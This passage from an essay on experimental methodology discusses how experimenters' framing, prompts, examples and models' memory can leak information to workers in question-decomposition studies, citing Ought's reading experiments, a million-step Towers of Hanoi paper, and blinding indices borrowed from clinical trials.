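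The experiments by Gu and colleagues also suggest that memory matters most when the window is incomplete. Models given every relevant document did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. When models searched for documents once and then answered, the advantage of real names was larger than with no documents, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of this increase arose because the search system found fewer of the right documents in the invented world, so it isn't a clean measure of how much a partial text helps a model remember. When models could alternate between searching and reasoning, the advantage was smaller than with no documents, by 5.2 and 10.3 points respectively.

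An experimenter can test for this by giving the worker its normal window with only the decisive sentence removed. Suppose the model answers 10 of 100 questions correctly with no text and 25 with these incomplete windows. Some of the extra 15 may be good inferences from the remaining sentences, so the experimenter needs to run the same comparison on unpublished texts. If the incomplete windows add only 5 correct answers per 100 on those texts, the other 10 probably come from memories that the windows triggered. The test has to use the windows from the actual tree, because the model may recognise one quote from a review but not another.

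## Can the experimenters' own framing reach the workers?

A worker who has never come across the text can still learn about it from the experimenters. They choose the claims, write the instructions and examples, and recruit the workers, and they usually hope for a particular result. Whatever they write in the general instructions reaches every node. Someone who checks the tree for leaks one subquestion at a time will probably miss a leak in the instructions, because they aren't part of any subquestion.

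Suppose an experimenter has read the review with the sulking husband, knows that the reviewer is joking for most of it, and adds "Watch out for sarcasm" to the instructions. This is sensible advice, but it gives the judge of the kite quote a reason to read it as mockery that the quote and the subclaim alone wouldn't have given. A practice example in which a kind phrase turns out to be an insult could have the same effect.

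Experimenters can also raise the score without telling the workers anything, by picking claims that suit the method or by choosing a scoring rule after seeing the answers. Hiding more from the workers won't prevent this, because every worker may already be answering from the window alone.

### What happened at Ought

Stuhlmüller confirmed in an online comment that Ought's early experiments used people who knew the research background. They knew what amplification was (roughly, getting better answers from a person by giving him many helpers), how it was supposed to work and what problem it was meant to solve. He wrote the comment after Ought had switched to judging finished answers in 2019. Ought used such people, he said, because they could give good feedback on a set-up that changed a lot from week to week. He thought scaling up any earlier would have been a mistake, and he planned longer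 experiments with paid contractors.

This background tells a worker what his answer is for, though not what the root question is. He may therefore add a fact he guesses the parent will need. The background also biases recruitment, because people who find the idea promising may try harder than contractors would, so a good result might not hold for other workers.

The chat and the shared strategy document from the 2018 Mosaic sessions could put information into nodes more directly. Even general strategy advice can do this, because reading tests use only a few types of question. Suppose the document said "If the question is about the author's tone, ask for the adjectives first." A worker who then got the subquestion "Which adjectives describe the letter?" could guess that the root question is about tone.

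The group's members also stayed mostly the same. Ought was confident that the group could learn to solve these reading questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, but said that getting this far had taken "iteration on this specific problem". A high score from such a group would partly reflect how well it had learned the test.

Ought ran into this again in 2019 with the album reviews. It had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win the game, but many of the strategies fitted the game's rules and the Pitchfork reviews too closely. Some were fairly general. In one, the judge always asks the experts what procedure he should use to choose between their answers, then follows it. In another, the experts have to say which parts of each answer are likely to be misleading. Ought thought none of the strategies was enough on its own.

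Such strategies don't give a worker any information about a particular review, but they make the method look more general than it is. Ought decided that its staff would develop strategies from then on, and that these should also work outside reading comprehension. That probably reduced the overfitting, but it also meant that the people who knew the most about the experiment's aims would decide how the workers should think. Ought also set up a review board of ten academics. Outside reviewers can spot a biased design, but they can't stop a hint from reaching a worker unless they read the instructions.

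In the 2020 film-review experiment, the same person wrote each root claim and the tree that supported it. These writers were employees who understood the goals, and they were told to write claims that depth-2 trees would support best. Ought listed this among the study's flaws. Choosing claims this way could make the method look better even if no worker learns anything extra. The writers could also put what they knew into the wording of subclaims, as any decomposer can.

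Ought argued that its mixed results suggest it hadn't happened to choose a narrow set of convenient claims. This is weak reassurance, because a poor method could get mixed results even on convenient claims and do worse on others. Ought also warned that untrained experts might argue less well for false claims than for true ones. Judges would then reject false claims because the experts had argued for them badly, and the experimenters would wrongly credit the method.

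Ought changed the judges' instructions during data collection, and those changes did reach the nodes. Because the changes were based on participants' feedback, a judge who was confused by one tree could affect how later judges treated another without speaking to them. This would matter most if judges finished most of the depth-1 steps before a change and most of the depth-2 steps after it, because differences between the depths could then be partly due to the instructions.

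Choosing the thresholds after seeing the data affected only the analysis. Ought had set a threshold beforehand from earlier work, but the set-up had since changed so much that the threshold was no longer useful. Ought also hadn't fixed the number of judgments per step. An experimenter who can keep collecting judgments and then choose how to combine them has many chances to find a good result, even when trying to be fair.

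### When one person writes all the prompts

In an experiment with language models, one researcher often writes the prompts for both the decomposer and the workers. Both prompts then reflect his idea of a good answer, even if the decomposer and workers run in separate contexts. If he tells the decomposer to turn every question about a reviewer's attitude into a question about adjectives, and tells the workers that adjectives usually reveal an attitude, he has supplied much of the method himself.

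Examples can do this less visibly. For a test on Ebert's reviews, a researcher might show every worker five solved subquestions about other Ebert reviews. A worker can learn from these that the text is a film review, that the critic likes irony and that the expected answer is usually "yes", even though the examples contain nothing from the test reviews. Examples about recipes could teach the same answer format without giving away this information.

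An early project by Ought shows how much of the decomposition a designer can do in advance. Its researchers trained GPT-2 to break down questions such as how many cells there are in a certain small frog. They found that the data had to be highly structured, so each example named two quantities and the operation that combines them. The frog example divided the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. Ought reported that the model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time on questions held back for testing. But the format's designers had already decided what a step should look like, so a good solution that used three quantities would have counted as wrong.

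Comparing two methods is harder still if their prompts differ, as they did in the study of factored decomposition by Radhakrishnan and colleagues.

### The million-step puzzle

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a task into more pieces than any other experiment described so far. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. They assigned each move to a separate agent, meaning a call to the small model GPT-4.1-mini in a fresh context.

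Every agent got the rules, the overall goal, a worked solution for three disks and the following procedure:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The rest of the prompt gave the previous move and the current position. The agent had to return its move and the new position, which went to the next agent. It therefore knew the root question and had a complete strategy for solving it. The experimenters had even chosen the right direction. Moving the smallest disk clockwise takes an even number of disks to the third peg, but an odd number to the second. (In the worked example with three disks, the smallest disk goes the other way.)

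None of this was a leak, because the designers meant the agents to have it. Meyerson and colleagues say that they defined the steps in advance and were testing whether models can execute a plan, not whether they have the insight to find one. They also report that models usually suggest this strategy themselves when not given one. A single model that saw the whole puzzle could therefore probably have written the procedure, but it might only have remembered it, because the puzzle is so well known.

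With the strategy given, the experiment mainly shows how to prevent errors from accumulating. For each move, the system collected answers from separate calls until one answer was three votes ahead. Suppose a call is wrong one time in 1,000. A chain of a million single calls would then almost certainly fail. If the errors are independent and a correct answer with probability p competes with one wrong answer, the chance that the wrong one wins by three votes is

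(1 − p)³ ÷ [p³ + (1 − p)³]

or about one in a billion when p is 0.999. The whole chain then succeeds about 99.9% of the time. This is an impressive result for reliability, and it would be useful in any experiment whose steps are already clear. It doesn't show that the agents could have divided up an unfamiliar problem.

Voting also can't correct a mistake that the shared prompt causes in every call. One move took 18 votes, far more than any other, because the agents kept misreading the position in similar ways. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for different calls, which would also make the result depend less on one author's phrasing.

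The experimenters' knowledge also helped outside the prompts. The program that read the answers rejected any whose new position didn't contain all 20 disks exactly once, so an agent that lost a disk couldn't pass on its mistake, even if no other agent would have noticed. This is good engineering, but most tasks, such as summarizing a film review, have no test this simple for a damaged answer.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the models did more of the splitting themselves. One agent proposed how to break a multiplication into two simpler problems and combine the results, others voted on the proposals, and the process could repeat up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Meyerson and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. The depth stayed the same while the number of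 votes increased, so the improvement reflects the effect of voting more than that of splitting. Isolating the effect of splitting would require a comparison with agents that answer the whole multiplication and vote just as often.

### Keeping the aim out of the instructions

Ought recommended having somebody write the root claims independently of the trees, so that nobody chooses a claim because he has already thought of a good argument. This would also help with unclear claims, which a second reader might catch. In reviewing its errors, Ought found that 5 of the 12 true claims that judges had wrongly rejected were ambiguous, and 3 of the 9 false claims they had accepted weren't necessarily false. Some independently written claims will be impossible to support with short quotes. The experimenters should count those as failures of the method rather than quietly drop them.

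The person who writes the instructions should not see the test items. He can practise on other texts of the same kind to learn what workers may find confusing. It is also better not to tell him which condition the experimenters hope will win, because he may then explain the task more carefully to the workers in that condition.

Once the experiment starts, the experimenters should freeze the instructions. If a serious problem comes up, they can fix it and either start again with new trees or record the date of the change and analyse the two periods separately. Freezing bad instructions wastes everyone's time, so it is worth running a pilot first and discarding its results.

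With language models, experimenters have to freeze the model too. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run human uplift studies, which measure how access to an AI system changes what people can do. One described a model that began to refuse more requests after an update, when the team could no longer use the earlier version. In a long decomposition experiment, such an update could change how the workers interpret the same instructions.

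The interviews also suggest that an experiment's purpose is hard to hide. People can see whether they are using an AI system, so their expectations of it can affect their results. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers can still hide the conditions from whoever grades or analyses the results, but that this solves only part of the problem. Decomposition experiments have an advantage, because a judge doesn't need to know whether his step belongs to a true claim or a false one. But the task may be odd enough for him to work out what the researchers hope to show.

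The people they interviewed also worried about participants sharing strategies, especially in classes, laboratories and workplaces. Their suggestions included scheduling groups at different times and offering an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit breaking the rules without penalty. Both would suit a project like the Mosaic sessions. The interviews show which problems experienced researchers run into, but not how much those problems change the results. Only 16 of the 53 people contacted took part, and none of the studies discussed in the paper was about decomposition.

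Preregistration means writing down the planned analysis, with a date outsiders can check, before collecting the data. For a tree of judgments, the plan should include the number of judgments per step, the rule for combining them, the threshold and the reasons for excluding a tree. This stops experimenters from fitting the analysis to the answers, but it doesn't keep information from the workers. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also suggested recording in advance what people expect the results to mean in the real world. Before a run like the million-step puzzle, for example, the team could write that success would be evidence of reliable execution but not of the ability to find a strategy.

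Experimenters who don't yet know a sensible threshold can choose one using some of the trees and test it on the rest. This makes the result less precise. With about 25 trees left for the test, an accuracy of 69% would have a margin of error of roughly 18 points.

A test in an unseen domain can show how much the instructions depend on one kind of text. Suppose a team develops its instructions on film reviews and then uses them unchanged on court rulings. Accuracy may fall simply because rulings are harder, so other workers should get plain instructions in both domains. Here are some invented results:

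| Instructions | Film reviews | Court rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Developed on film reviews | 72% | 61% |
| Plain | 64% | 60% |

The special instructions add eight points on film reviews but only one on rulings, so about seven of the eight come from fitting the instructions to film reviews. The team can run this test only once per domain, because if it improves the instructions after seeing the rulings, the rulings are no longer unseen.

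### Asking workers which question they served

The experimenter can also ask workers which root question they think they were helping to answer, and should offer each worker the real question and a decoy that fits the same window. For the kite quote, the real question could be whether the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations, and the decoy whether the reviewer thinks the husband's part is badly written. The experimenter should ask only after the worker's last task on that text, because the options reveal the root question.

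Clinical researchers do something similar when they ask patients whether they think they got the real treatment or a placebo. Bang's blinding index, which can be borrowed for decomposition experiments, summarises the answers in one group:

index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ everyone asked

The index is 1 if everyone guesses right, 0 if right and wrong guesses are equally common, and −1 if everyone guesses wrong. Suppose that of 40 workers assigned to the question about gender relations, 24 guess right, 10 guess wrong and 6 are unsure. The index is then (24 − 10) ÷ 40 = 0.35.

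Medical researchers don't agree on the cutoff for unblinding. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, counts a group as "unblinded" at 0.2 or above. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a trial of chiropractic treatment, accepts anything up to 0.30. A result of 0.35 exceeds both limits, but with only 40 workers the 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.61.

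How the experimenter asks can change the index. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, describe a heart trial in which 29% of patients at one hospital answered "I don't know", compared with 72% at another. They think the difference came from how staff and patients talked to each other, and they recommend making everyone guess. If the six unsure workers had to guess and split evenly, the index would stay at 0.35, but it could rise or fall if more of them guessed one way than the other.

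Bang's index also assumes that people with no information would choose each option equally often. In an acupuncture trial that Petroff and colleagues cite, 33 of 44 patients who got real acupuncture thought it was real, and so did 36 of 45 who got a sham version. Bang's index is 0.50 for the first group and −0.60 for the second, although similar shares of both groups thought their acupuncture was real. Petroff and colleagues instead subtract the second group's share from the first's. The result is 75% − 80%, or −0.05, which gives no sign that patients knew which treatment they had received.

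An experimenter can use this version by putting the same subquestion and quote into two trees with different root questions. All the workers at that node see the same window. If they also have the same instructions and were randomly assigned to the trees, a real difference in their guesses must come from something else, such as a remark in a chat. With more than two root questions, the experimenter would have to compare them in pairs, because Petroff and colleagues see no easy way to extend their index to more groups.

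However, this comparison can't detect a hint in the general instructions, since both groups read them. To detect one, the experimenter needs outsiders who see the same windows but not the instructions, the examples or the strategy document. Suppose 18 of 40 outsiders guess right, 14 guess wrong and 8 are unsure, which gives an index of 0.10. The workers' index of 0.35 is 0.25 higher, and the framing may explain the difference. The experimenter would need about 190 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large.

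This test is easier to run with language models. The experimenter can give a fresh copy of the model the worker's exact prompt, ask it to choose between the two root questions, and then repeat the test without the instructions and examples. Every node can be tested this way without affecting the original workers' answers.

A worker who guesses the root question hasn't necessarily used it, and some framing changes answers without revealing the question. The sentence "Watch out for sarcasm" fits almost any root question about a film review, but it could make judges more suspicious of every quote. To measure that effect, the experimenter has to remove the sentence for a random half of the workers and compare their answers with those of the other half.
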